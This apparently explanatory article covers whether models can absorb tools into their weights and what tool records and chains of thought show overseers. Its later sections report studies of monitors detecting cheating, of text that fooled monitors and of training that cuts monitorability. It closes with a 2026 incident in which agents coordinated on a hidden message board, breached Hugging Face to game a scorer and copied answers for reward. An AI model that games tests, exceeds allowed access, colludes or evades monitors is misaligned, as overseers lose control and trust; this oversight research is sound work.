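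It is less certain how far the new ability extends. Zhou and colleagues also tested the model on MindCube, a set of questions about scenes photographed from several viewpoints. The absorbed share there was 249%, but MindCube has its own training set, which supplied more than a quarter of the pool of training tasks. The share was between 46% and 54% on three tests without a matching training set, two of camera position and movement and one of depth. The main benchmark also favours the tools, because the team used the tools' outputs to write and filter the questions, although people checked the answers.

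Another test measured more directly how well the model had learned the tools' function. The model had to write out what a tool would have returned, such as the corners of a box around an object or a distance in metres, and software scored how closely this matched the tool's real output, from 0 to 100. The score rose from 45.6 to 61.6 as training on the two views progressed. The model had become a rough substitute for the tools, often accurate enough to choose among six answers but perhaps not to guide a robot's hand.

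### Absorbing the function while keeping the skill

A model that learns to work without a tool may lose the ability to use it. In *SkillCore*, the models mostly stopped loading skills they still needed. Zhou and colleagues found the same risk when they varied the training data.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Score without tools (%) | Score with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 66.5 |
| Learning to use the tools | 40.1 | 91.3 |
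| Final answers only | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| Tool-free view only | 71.1 | 62.6 |
| Tool-use view only | 42.2 | 89.0 |
| Both views | 72.7 | 91.3 |

The model trained only on final answers never called a tool again, even when tools were available. The model trained only on the tool-free view called tools on 40.3% of questions, but with no limit on calls it averaged 51 calls, many of them repetitive, on each of those questions. The model trained on both views used tools on 81.5% of questions and averaged fewer than two calls on each of those.

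The two aims compete only if one view dominates. Zhou and colleagues trained the model to minimise

L = L_tool-free + λ L_tool-use

where each term measures how poorly the model predicts the text of one view, and λ sets the weight of the tool-use view. With λ at 0.5, the scores were 72.7% without tools and 91.3% with them. Lowering λ to 0.2 cost about two points with tools. Raising it to 1.5 cost almost ten points without tools and gained nothing with them. Between 0.5 and 1.0, the model kept nearly all of both abilities.

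A developer may want both because of cost. On this benchmark, answers used an average of 274 tokens without tools and 2,480 with them, so a system could answer easy questions directly and use tools when accuracy matters more. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the model can identify which questions to answer directly.

The larger models learned somewhat more of the tools' function. Versions with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters scored 76.3% and 75.0% without tools, while all three sizes scored between 91.3% and 91.9% with them. Once a model uses the tools competently, the specialist software handles most of the perception, and model size matters less.

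### Withdrawing a tool during training

Cui and colleagues tried a different method, which gradually withdraws the tools. The model first learns to use them and to predict their outputs. During reinforcement learning, the scaffold then blocks a growing share of the model's tool calls, reaching all of them by step 500 of 600. For each blocked call, the model has to write the output it expects and continue from there. The tool still runs, but its output is hidden from the model, so training can reward the model for matching that output as well as for answering correctly. A copy of the model that is given the real output also guides the model's next tokens, as in on-policy distillation.

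The final model averaged 74.3 across eleven benchmarks without tools, compared with 70.8 for the same starting model after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its internalisation rate for surviving evidence was 0.42, three times the 0.14 measured after ordinary tool training. Without the initial practice in predicting the tools' outputs, the average fell to 71.5 and the rate to 0.18. Penalising tool calls alone produced a rate of 0.13, so discouraging a model from using a tool does not teach it to do the tool's work.

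Some of the individual gains look larger than they are. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the new method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11.9 points, but ordinary training had lowered the original model's score from 78.5 to 73.3. Models that still used tools did better, scoring up to 88.2 on V*, compared with 85.2 for the new method, and 88.2 on a text-reading test, compared with 81.2. Those models were trained differently, so the gaps can't be attributed entirely to the tools, but lost detail is a plausible cause on V*.

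These three teams trained only open vision models with at most 35 billion parameters, and most of the questions have short answers that software can check. Nobody has published a similar experiment on the weights of a leading commercial model, or on an agent that needs a tool's results throughout hours of work. When Zhou and colleagues attached their tools to GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on their main benchmark rose from 48.8% to 72.9%. Strong general models can therefore lack what a specialist tool provides, but the result doesn't show how much of it they could learn.

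### Predicting what a program will do

Running code is in one way a better test than vision, because the program and its input give the model everything it needs to work out the result.

*CWM* (2025) describes a Meta model trained on line-by-line records of Python programs as they ran. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of short functions, it predicted the output correctly 94% of the time when it reasoned in words first and 88% when it wrote out the program's state after each line. When it had to give the result in the same format without the intermediate states, it was right less than 60% of the time. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) extends the idea to debugging with models that predict a program's next state after a command such as stepping into a function.

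Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, turned similar records into ordinary explanations of what each program did. Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.5% on CRUXEval after fine-tuning on a mixture that included these explanations, and 48.5% when the mixture left them out. The team then trained CWM to use its predictions instead of running the tests. The model writes a solution to a competition problem, predicts its output on the sample tests, compares this with the correct output, and then submits or repairs the program.

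| Feedback on the draft program | CodeContests problems solved (%) | LiveCodeBench problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| The model's own prediction | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Real execution | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Prediction provided about half the benefit of running the code. This fraction is rough because the model without feedback had trained only to solve problems, and the whole benefit of execution was less than five points. Qwen3-32B, which lacked the training, solved fewer problems with the loop than without it because it often mispredicted the outputs and ignored the feedback. Maimon and colleagues name heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers, as the main weakness of the trained models, and they tested only single-file programs.

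Learning to predict a program's execution may not help an agent that can run the program. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by CWM's developers with a smaller model. Adding the Python records to the model's training raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%, but left its score on SWE-bench Verified, where agents can test their repairs, almost unchanged (18.6% to 18.4%).

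Chen and colleagues also tested how well recent models can predict what longer programs do without using tools. They used 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, each with one input that produces a short run and one that produces a longer run. In one case, a loop repeats five times in the short run and 1,002 times in the long one. The models also had to give the values of certain variables partway through the long run and just after the loop ended.

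| GPT-5.6 Sol, % correct | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reasoning effort | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| Minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

This was the strongest of the four model families tested, and most of its ability depended on written reasoning. The longer inputs also changed which parts of a program ran and how long the answers were, so the length of the run can't explain the whole decline. The study tested models as released, so it doesn't show how much special training would help.

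The hardest cases came from one library routine that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. The best of seven model settings answered 6 of the routine's 120 questions correctly, and the other six settings got none right. Chen and colleagues had obtained all 120 correct answers by running the code.

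## What a model cannot absorb from its tools

Failures like these might only mean that the models were too small or had too little room to work out the answer. Whether a better model could do without a tool depends on what the tool does. Some tools store facts that would otherwise take up space in the weights, and some do computation the network would otherwise have to do. Others provide information about events after training ended, or change something outside the system.

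### Facts and parameters

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares models that memorise facts with models that look them up. Each fact in the study consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne", "birthplace" and "Germany".

Their limit on memorisation comes from counting. If a model has P parameters of b bits each, its weights have at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and each setting produces one fixed set of answers. A model design that can learn any possible database therefore needs at least as many settings as there are databases. With N names, and V_a possible values for each attribute a, this gives

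P ≥ (N/b) Σ log₂ V_a, summed over all attributes

The number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts, however the developer trains the model.

Looking facts up in a database has no such limit. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do this with at most eight layers. It identifies the attribute in a question, copies the name into a query, and copies the returned value into its answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of names or values, so the same weights work with a database of any size. The proof assumes that questions follow fixed templates and fit in the context window, and that the database always returns the right value. It shows that such weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

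To test this, the team trained tiny transformers, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, on made-up biographies that listed each person's birthplace, birth date, address and occupation. Models that had to memorise the biographies needed roughly eight more parameters for each additional fact to reach 95% recall. When models could query a database, the required size stopped rising at around 1,000 facts. Models trained on fewer facts than that memorised their training database and did badly on a new one, while those trained on more learned to write queries that also worked on unfamiliar databases.

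The formula describes the worst case, in which any combination of values is possible. Real facts overlap, and the models needed fewer parameters when the team made family members share a birthplace, address and occupation. But a 16-bit parameter holds fewer than 16 bits of facts, which raises the number of parameters needed. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter and cites another of 3.6.

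Suppose a company has a table with a billion entries, each containing 40 bits that can't be predicted from the other entries. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter would need about 20 billion parameters to memorise all 40 billion bits, and one that stores 3.6 bits per parameter would need about 11 billion. The values themselves would take 5 gigabytes on a disk, compared with 40 gigabytes for 20 billion 16-bit parameters.

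Memorising the table would be wasteful but possible. The open models in Li's study have up to 1.6 trillion parameters, and Li cites an estimate that about a trillion would be enough to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, after 100 passes through the data. But 20 billion parameters is probably too few for a general model, which also needs its weights for language and reasoning. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, partly because structured knowledge takes up some of the space. If a model could use only 1% of its capacity for the table, it would need 2 trillion parameters.

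Better training methods may not change this much. Newer models reason as well as much larger old ones, but Li argues that facts don't compress the way procedures do. A model may narrow an institution's founding year to about 500 possibilities, but storing the exact year still takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500). Li tested this with questions about obscure facts, such as founding years and the work of little-known researchers. Across 100 open models, accuracy rose by 0.0013 a month after controlling for size, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The trend in general benchmarks would predict a rise of 0.0129. Li chose facts that nobody could derive, so this result doesn't extend to knowledge that follows from a few principles.

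Adding facts to a finished model can also damage its existing abilities. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 made-up facts. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The smaller models lost the most, but even the larger ones declined after about 10,000 facts. Training the models to query a database instead took fewer than 20 steps and left their scores almost unchanged.

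### Computation and code

Each forward pass does a fixed amount of work, so the number of tokens a model writes limits how much it can compute without tools. Tools provide additional computation. *Modeling Tool Use in Transformers via Computation Oracles* treats them as oracles, which in complexity theory are black boxes that solve some problem in a single step. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) study what tools add to recurrent models, which carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next.

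In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu prove two theorems comparing a language model that can run code with the same model restricted to text. They start from an earlier argument that reinforcement learning can only change the probabilities of answers the original model could already produce. A network normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so Lin and Xu count an output as reachable only if its probability is above some threshold ε.

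Their example of an output that a model can reach only with a tool uses a random oracle, an imaginary function that assigns each input a random string of m bits and always returns the same string for the same input. A model can get the string by calling the function, but without that access it has to guess, which multiplies its probability of success by 2^(−m). For m = 256, that is about one in 10^77, so the probability falls below any practical threshold.

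This proof depends on the function having no pattern to learn. Real hash functions such as SHA-256, which Lin and Xu mention as the practical counterpart, are short public algorithms. A model that has learned the algorithm could in principle work through it step by step in text, although a single mistake would make the result wrong. The theorem is more like the storage limit than it looks, because a random oracle is in effect an enormous table that the model was never trained on.

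The theorem also assumes that a model with a tool can do everything it could do without one, by not calling the tool. This is possible with suitable weights, but Ma and colleagues found that vision models sometimes got questions wrong that they would otherwise have answered correctly, just because the prompt included a tool's description.

Lin and Xu's other theorem is more relevant to ordinary work. It shows that for any token budget, there is a problem size beyond which code still fits in the budget but the written calculation does not. A program that tests ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, while checking each number in writing takes at least ten million. One line of Python can solve a system of 1,000 equations, but writing out the standard elimination method involves hundreds of millions of arithmetic steps.

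The comparison requires both versions to follow the same algorithm, because a model restricted to text might find a shortcut, such as a formula for adding the numbers from 1 to 10,000,000. The program is also short only if its data are already in a file. A system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns has a million coefficients, and if the model had to type them into the program, most of the saving would disappear. A larger budget lets the model solve larger problems in text, but for any budget some problems are still too large.

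Lin and Xu also tested models on competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. Across repeated attempts, the model with Python solved problems that the text-only model did not. The advantage extended to problems that mainly require insight, so it can't all have come from avoiding long calculations.

### The arithmetic theorem

Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, make a stronger claim about a simpler task. A model has to judge whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to M − 1 and c is from 0 to 2M − 2. For numbers a and b up to 999, there are about 2 billion combinations of a, b and c. They argue that without a tool, any nearly optimal learning method must store an amount of information about its training examples that grows at least as fast as M³. With a tool that checks sums, the required amount falls to zero.

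The bound looks too strong for addition. Kang and colleagues take it from a general theorem about learners that must memorise their examples, but addition follows a rule. Adding digit by digit requires only 200 cases, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. Weights that implemented this procedure could check every sum without storing anything about the training examples, just as a model with the tool can. The result is better understood as a limit on models that learn each sum as a separate fact.

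An experiment by Kang and colleagues is consistent with this reading. They asked small Llama models to check calculations involving more and more three-digit numbers. Without a tool, the one-billion-parameter model became much less accurate as the calculations grew, while the three-billion-parameter model stayed accurate. Letting the smaller model write and run code largely prevented its decline. In this case, giving the model a tool had a similar effect to adding two billion parameters.

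A calculator applies a short procedure that a network can learn, at least for numbers of moderate length. A search through millions of possibilities may also follow a short procedure, but most of its value comes from carrying out all the steps. Even a model that has learned the procedure exactly may be unable to finish the search.

### Chess without search

Chess provides one measure of how much search a fixed network can approximate. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, examines many possible continuations before it moves. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), a Google DeepMind team led by Anian Ruoss trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from ten million games, which produced about 15 billion examples and equals roughly 24 years of search on a single processor.

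The largest network had 270 million parameters and chose its moves without looking ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. A network can therefore learn much of what search finds and apply it with a fixed amount of computation per move.

The network remained roughly 400 rating points weaker than the version of Stockfish that had taught it. Under the standard Elo formula, a player who is 400 points weaker has an expected score of

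1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11

or about 9% of the available points. Search is most useful in positions where the obvious move fails for a reason several moves deep, and these are the positions in which a learned judgement is least reliable.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case. Its rules never change, the network receives almost everything relevant to its decision, and Stockfish can label as many positions as the developers have the compute for. Even so, the network received only the current position, so it could not tell when a position had occurred three times, which lets a player claim a draw. The team had to use ordinary code to check for repetition. A larger network would not have fixed this, because the history of the game was not in its input.

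### Information newer than the weights

A model's weights also can't contain facts that arise after training, such as a price that the market sets today or a number that a colleague has just typed into a workbook. A well-trained model can still have expectations about them. It might know that the price rarely moves by more than 2% in a day, and its best guess may be close. But no amount of capacity lets it distinguish between outcomes that were equally likely given everything in its training data.

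Zhao and colleagues held that OPHSD training can put a scaffold's procedure into the weights, but not its live access to outside tools. A model could memorise many of the past cases that their legal scaffold retrieved and learn how to compare them with a new one. But it could not learn a judgment published after its training ended, and a plausible but false citation would be worse than none.

The same limit applies to old information that the developer never had, such as a company's private records. A scaffold can put the current contents of a file into the prompt before the model starts, or a person can paste them in, so the model doesn't have to request the information itself. But the system needs some route from the outside world to the model's input. Training can then improve the model's judgement about what to ask for and how far to trust the reply.

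More frequent retraining makes the weights less out of date. Suppose a developer retrains a model every 30 days and each new version takes 10 days to prepare. The information in the current version is then between 10 and 40 days old. If a fact changes at random about once every 100 days, the chance that it is still correct after u days is e^(−u/100). Averaged over the month, this is

(100/30) × (e^(−0.1) − e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.78

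so about 22% of such facts would be wrong at any time. For facts that change once every ten years, the figure would be less than 1%. For a share price that changes every second, essentially every stored value would be wrong, and daily retraining would make no practical difference.

Retraining therefore reduces the number of facts a system has to look up, but doesn't eliminate lookups. Updating a database can also be an alternative to retraining. The models that Houliston and colleagues trained to write queries could use new entries without changing their weights, while the memorising models would have needed further training, which could have made them forget other things.

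### Acting outside the model

A model's output is text until something else acts on it. However well a model writes an email, it doesn't reach anybody unless software sends it or a person copies it into a mail program. Even a model that knew every email protocol would need a connection to a mail server to send the message.

Experiments involve both action and new information. A model may predict well whether a reaction will work, based on similar reactions, but running the reaction can show that the prediction is wrong. It isn't always obvious from a tool's name whether a model could absorb what it does. RDKit, which Ye and colleagues' chemistry model still needed, applies fixed rules that a network could in principle learn, while a laboratory robot that mixes the chemicals supplies information that no network can compute from its weights.

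Programs differ in the same way. If a program depends only on a fixed input, working out its output is only computation, which is why Maimon and colleagues could partly replace execution with prediction. If the program charges a customer's card or checks a server to see whether a seat is still free, correctly predicting its output doesn't make the payment or reserve the seat.

These limits require less scaffolding than they might seem to. A model with a command line and a network connection can read files, fetch prices, send messages and operate laboratory equipment. The training experiments with scaffolds show that most of the rules about when and how to do these things can move into the weights. The system still needs the connection, permission to use it, and a machine or person at the other end.

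### Impossible and merely expensive

Storage and computation are mostly questions of cost at the sizes that matter in practice, because a developer can often pay for a larger model or longer reasoning. A theorem about all possible databases or all problem sizes doesn't show whether a particular table or calculation will fit in a particular model.

Larger models do remember more. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, from broad fields to subjects with fewer than 50 publications, and scored how closely each reference matched a real one. They fitted the results for 16 of the models with

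quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The two variables explained about 60% of the variation. In the middle of the range, a Llama model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher.

Because the formula is logarithmic, each equal step in quality requires multiplying the model's size. The formula also implies that a model must be larger to reach the same quality on a rare topic as on a common one. The fit doesn't separate the effect of how often the model saw a fact from the effect of how many facts the topic contains. In either case, a company's obscure internal table is a poor candidate for memorisation, whereas a database can return rare entries as easily as common ones.

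Every parameter that stores such a table also adds computation when the model runs. A dense network, one that uses all its parameters for each token, performs roughly two operations per parameter per token. The 20 billion parameters in the earlier example would therefore add 40 billion operations per token, or 20 trillion over a 500-token answer, whether or not the user asked about the table. Suppose an eight-billion-parameter model could instead look up an entry using 100 extra tokens. Each lookup would take 1.6 trillion operations, so looking up entries would take less computation than storing the table unless the answer needed more than 12 entries.

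This calculation favours lookup less for a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters in such models predicted their factual knowledge better than the number used per token. Developers can therefore add storage without a proportional increase in computation, though they still need enough memory to hold all the weights. Lookup also takes time. Houliston and colleagues note that recall from weights is more efficient at the moment of use, since the model answers without writing a query or waiting for a reply. This makes common, stable facts good candidates for the weights.

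Longer chains of thought are similarly inefficient. If a model with 20 billion parameters used just one token to test each of ten million numbers, it would perform about 4 × 10^17 operations, while an ordinary computer can run a simple loop of that length in seconds. A model with a large enough context window that made no mistakes could do it, but nobody with access to a Python interpreter would have a reason to use a model this way.

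A developer who wants to remove a tool can start by asking whether the right answer follows from the model's input and information that existed when training ended. If it does, a large enough model with enough time could in principle produce the answer, and the choice between model and tool depends on accuracy, speed and price. If the answer depends on this morning's data or on something happening in the world, the system needs an outside connection, however capable the model becomes.

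## What explicit tool calls show an overseer

The scaffold that handles each tool call can save the request and the result for an overseer. The argument that scaffolds are the more transparent design relies on these records. But some parts of an agent's session record are much more reliable than others, and the record leaves out some of what an overseer would most like to know.

The scaffold records each tool call, its arguments and its result, and an overseer can normally treat this record as fact. The model may also write down a reason for the call, but this is the model's own account, and the scaffold can't check it. The computation that chose the call happens inside the network, where the overseer can't see it.

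### The same figure from a database and from the weights

Suppose a manager asks how many orders a company shipped in March, and the system answers 4,182. In one version, an agent queries the company's database. In the other, a model trained on the company's records answers from memory.

| | Obtained through a query | Recalled from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Call and arguments | The exact query, with its dates and filters | None |
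| Returned result | 4,182, with the time of the reply | None |
| Stated reason | Perhaps a note that the query leaves out returned goods | Perhaps an explanation written along with the answer |
| Computation behind the choice | Hidden | Hidden |

An auditor can rerun an agent's database query. If the query wrongly selected orders by payment date, the auditor can see the mistake and correct that one condition. If the agent ran five queries and reported only the most flattering result, the other four are in the record too. Rerunning a query reproduces the original result only if the database keeps old versions of its entries, since customers may have cancelled orders in the meantime.

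The auditor can also check the recalled figure against the database, and may find that the right number is 4,310. But the auditor would have little evidence of what caused the error. The model might have learned an old version of the table, confused March with April, or counted something else. Asking the model again only shows whether it gives the same answer, and asking it to explain only produces another statement from the model.

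Even a complete record of the query doesn't show why the agent chose one date over another. Some calls are also hard to read, such as the long scripts that programming agents often send. When an agent calls a subagent, it passes the question to another model whose computation is just as hidden.

### What the chain of thought adds

How much an overseer should want to see a model's chain of thought is partly an empirical question. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of experiments on it in December 2025. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is cheating. The monitor was usually another model, GPT-5 Thinking. For each session, it saw only the actions (the tool calls, their results and the final answer), only the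 chain of thought, or everything.

A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor without being a full or accurate account of the computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes the same distinction and requires only that, whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning appear in the text in a form the monitor can read.

The difficulty in testing this is knowing the right answer. Guan and colleagues used three kinds of experiment to get around it:

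- They changed something in the prompt, for instance by adding a hint that a professor favours answer D, and measured whether the model's behaviour changed. The monitor then had to judge whether the hint had influenced the answer.
- They chose problems with few possible solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three routes to the answer, so a model that gets it right almost certainly took one of them, and the monitor has to find which.
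- They set tasks in which the outcome gives the behaviour away. If a programming task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have subverted the tests.

The score multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that is right 99% of the time on each kind of case scores 0.98, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike plain accuracy, this score doesn't change just because one model cheats more often than another.

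The hint experiments need an adjusted detection score because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint. With it, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks that option in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 85%, of cases. This is a rise of 60 points, so the hint must account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the matching answers, and a monitor that flags 71% of them gets the maximum detection score. The hint actually accounts for 80/85, or 94%, of them, so the scoring is somewhat generous and a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get the maximum score.

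Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did significantly better than monitors that saw only the actions, at every level of reasoning effort. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Guan and colleagues conclude that an overseer who sees only actions or short chains of thought may not reliably detect safety-relevant behaviour.

This result is less damaging to tool calls than it looks, because only six of the 13 evaluations involve tools. In the other seven, the "actions" are just the final answer. Many of the evaluations also concern why a model did something or how it reached a result, which a record of actions was never likely to show. Such a record is much more useful for finding out whether an agent deleted a file than whether a hint swayed it.

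The full record can also mislead an overseer. When OpenAI monitored its own training runs, text in the agent's final response fooled the monitors in a small number of cases. This text had probably developed to fool the model grading the agent. The experiments also used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may be better at reading other OpenAI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable chain of thought of the models tested, but it was relatively easy to monitor from its actions.

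*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) separates what a chain of thought contains from what a given monitor gets out of it. Let α_prompt be the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt, and α_CoT the accuracy of the best possible monitor that also sees the chain of thought. The value of the chain of thought is then

δ = α_CoT − α_prompt

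Suppose these accuracies are 70% and 90%, so δ is 20 points, and a real monitor with both texts reaches 75%. A better monitor could recover the remaining 15 points, but none could exceed 90% because the text doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

### Longer reasoning and smaller models

Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that a developer could replace a model running at low reasoning effort with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get higher monitorability at about the same capability. This takes more computation per answer, which they call a monitorability tax. The result is the closest thing to a test of Christiano's claim that a weaker model with more visible structure is safer at equal capability. The match is inexact because the smaller model makes up the difference with its own written reasoning instead of a richer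 scaffold.

Training can also reduce monitorability, at least when that is the goal. Guan and colleagues rewarded one model for chains of thought that made its later actions hard to predict, and its monitorability dropped sharply, mostly because it wrote much less. In another run, they penalised the model for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Only one of the 13 evaluations showed a decline, so a developer who ran a narrower set of tests could easily have missed it.

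Ordinary reinforcement learning did no lasting damage to monitorability in the two large training runs examined, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in training and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex run. Two runs at one company are weak evidence for a general rule. OpenAI has since published many of the datasets and added results for several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, to its release documents.

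*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports that monitors restricted to actions did much worse than those that saw the chain of thought. Looped models run the same layers several times for each token, so they compute more without writing more. For the small model Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, action-only monitors did even worse on some tasks as the number of loops increased. In several examples, the final answer became shorter and no longer explained how a cue in the prompt had affected it, although the chain of thought still did. The study presents these examples as illustrations, not as evidence that the model was hiding anything.

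### What models can do without writing it down

A chain of thought can help an overseer only with thinking that the model writes out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's tendency to write out its reasoning from its need to do so. A model that merely tends to write it out might stop after a change in training, so an overseer can rely more on the chain of thought when the model can't do the task without it. Korbak and colleagues complained that existing tests didn't separate the two, and called for tests of how much models can do without writing out their reasoning.

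*Think Fast* (2026) provides such a test. It estimates a time horizon like METR's, but for models answering without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about 3 minutes of human working time. That corresponds to roughly 1,500 tokens of reasoning by o3-mini, which the study uses as a second measure of difficulty. The horizon doubled about every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days), around half as fast as an earlier estimate for models that can reason in writing.

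At that rate, the silent horizon would take about 4.4 years to reach one hour. The ends of the confidence interval give 2.0 and 8.2 years, so the forecast is very uncertain. For now, an agent that works for hours on a hard problem has to write out much of its thinking. But many things an overseer cares about take less than three minutes of thought. In one of Guan and colleagues' evaluations, the model couldn't complete the task because it lacked a tool or some information, and it sometimes claimed to have completed it anyway. A lie like that needs hardly any reasoning, and this was the only outcome-based evaluation where they found cases that were truly impossible to monitor.

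Research on the network's internal states also suggests that the written steps help produce the answer on harder tasks. If a model had settled on its answer before it began to write, researchers should be able to predict that answer from its early internal states. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that such predictions can succeed on relatively simple tasks. On tasks that require combining several steps, early predictions may be little better than chance, and the answer becomes reliably predictable only in the last step or two. The chain of thought is therefore more likely to be part of the calculation on a hard question than on an easy one, where the model may have reached its answer before writing.

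### Monitoring after absorption

Training a tool's function into the weights removes the call and the result from the record. The spatial model that Zhou and colleagues trained can state how far away an object is as if it had measured the distance. With the tools attached, an overseer could compare that statement with the tool's output, but without them the overseer has only the statement. Similarly, the trained model in Zhao and colleagues' legal experiment kept citing past cases after the scaffold that retrieved them was removed, which left no retrieval results to check the citations against.

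Training a model in a scaffold's procedure removes less from the record available to an overseer. Ye and colleagues' spreadsheet model still works through a command line, so an overseer can see its edits as commands. Its stated reasons are harder to trust, because it learned some of them from corrections that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in the model's voice. Those reasons may still predict what the model does next, which is all that monitorability requires.

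Shorter transcripts after absorption could make oversight harder or easier. Guan and colleagues' results suggest that a system is harder to monitor when it writes out less of its reasoning. But much of the missing text may be scaffold instructions and tool output, and an overseer with less to read might miss fewer problems.

None of these experiments measured monitorability before and after absorption, but existing methods could do so. A researcher could choose a behaviour that software can label, such as overwriting cells the user had filled in, and test how well the same monitor detects it in sessions from the original model with the specialised scaffold and from the trained model without the scaffold. The tasks in both sets should be similarly difficult. The monitor should see only the actions in one condition and the full sessions in another, to show whether any loss of monitorability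 came from missing calls or from less detailed reasoning.

### The Hugging Face record

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. The incident left a large record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

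Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. They reconstructed who had written what, how the agents divided up the work and when the attack began. They also tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that sent them. The results indicated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but many of the transcripts had gaps, so they captured only a little over 90% of it.

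From the agents' messages and reasoning, METR concluded that they broke into the site holding test material mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. Their actions alone would have suggested that they wanted the test answers. The evidence about their motives is their own account, but it came from many agents and was consistent with what they did.

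All of this came weeks after the event. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists the earlier chances to step in:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace the activity to a message board, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
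| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken over the service that hosted the board, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that the activity is probably related to the Hugging Face breach and begins containment |

People had seen the message board more than six weeks before the breach. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still had not recognised its significance in early July. A record helps only if someone reads it in time, recognises what it means and is able to stop the run.

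Some of the record was also used in training before anyone had read it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a case from OpenAI's report in which an agent had to recreate a program. The agent exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward, which can make such behaviour more likely.

It is hard for people to read this many transcripts in time. Many ran to millions of tokens. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for a million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 years of full-time work. METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, spending about $400,000 on model usage. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The reading agents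 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had deliberately misled the investigators.

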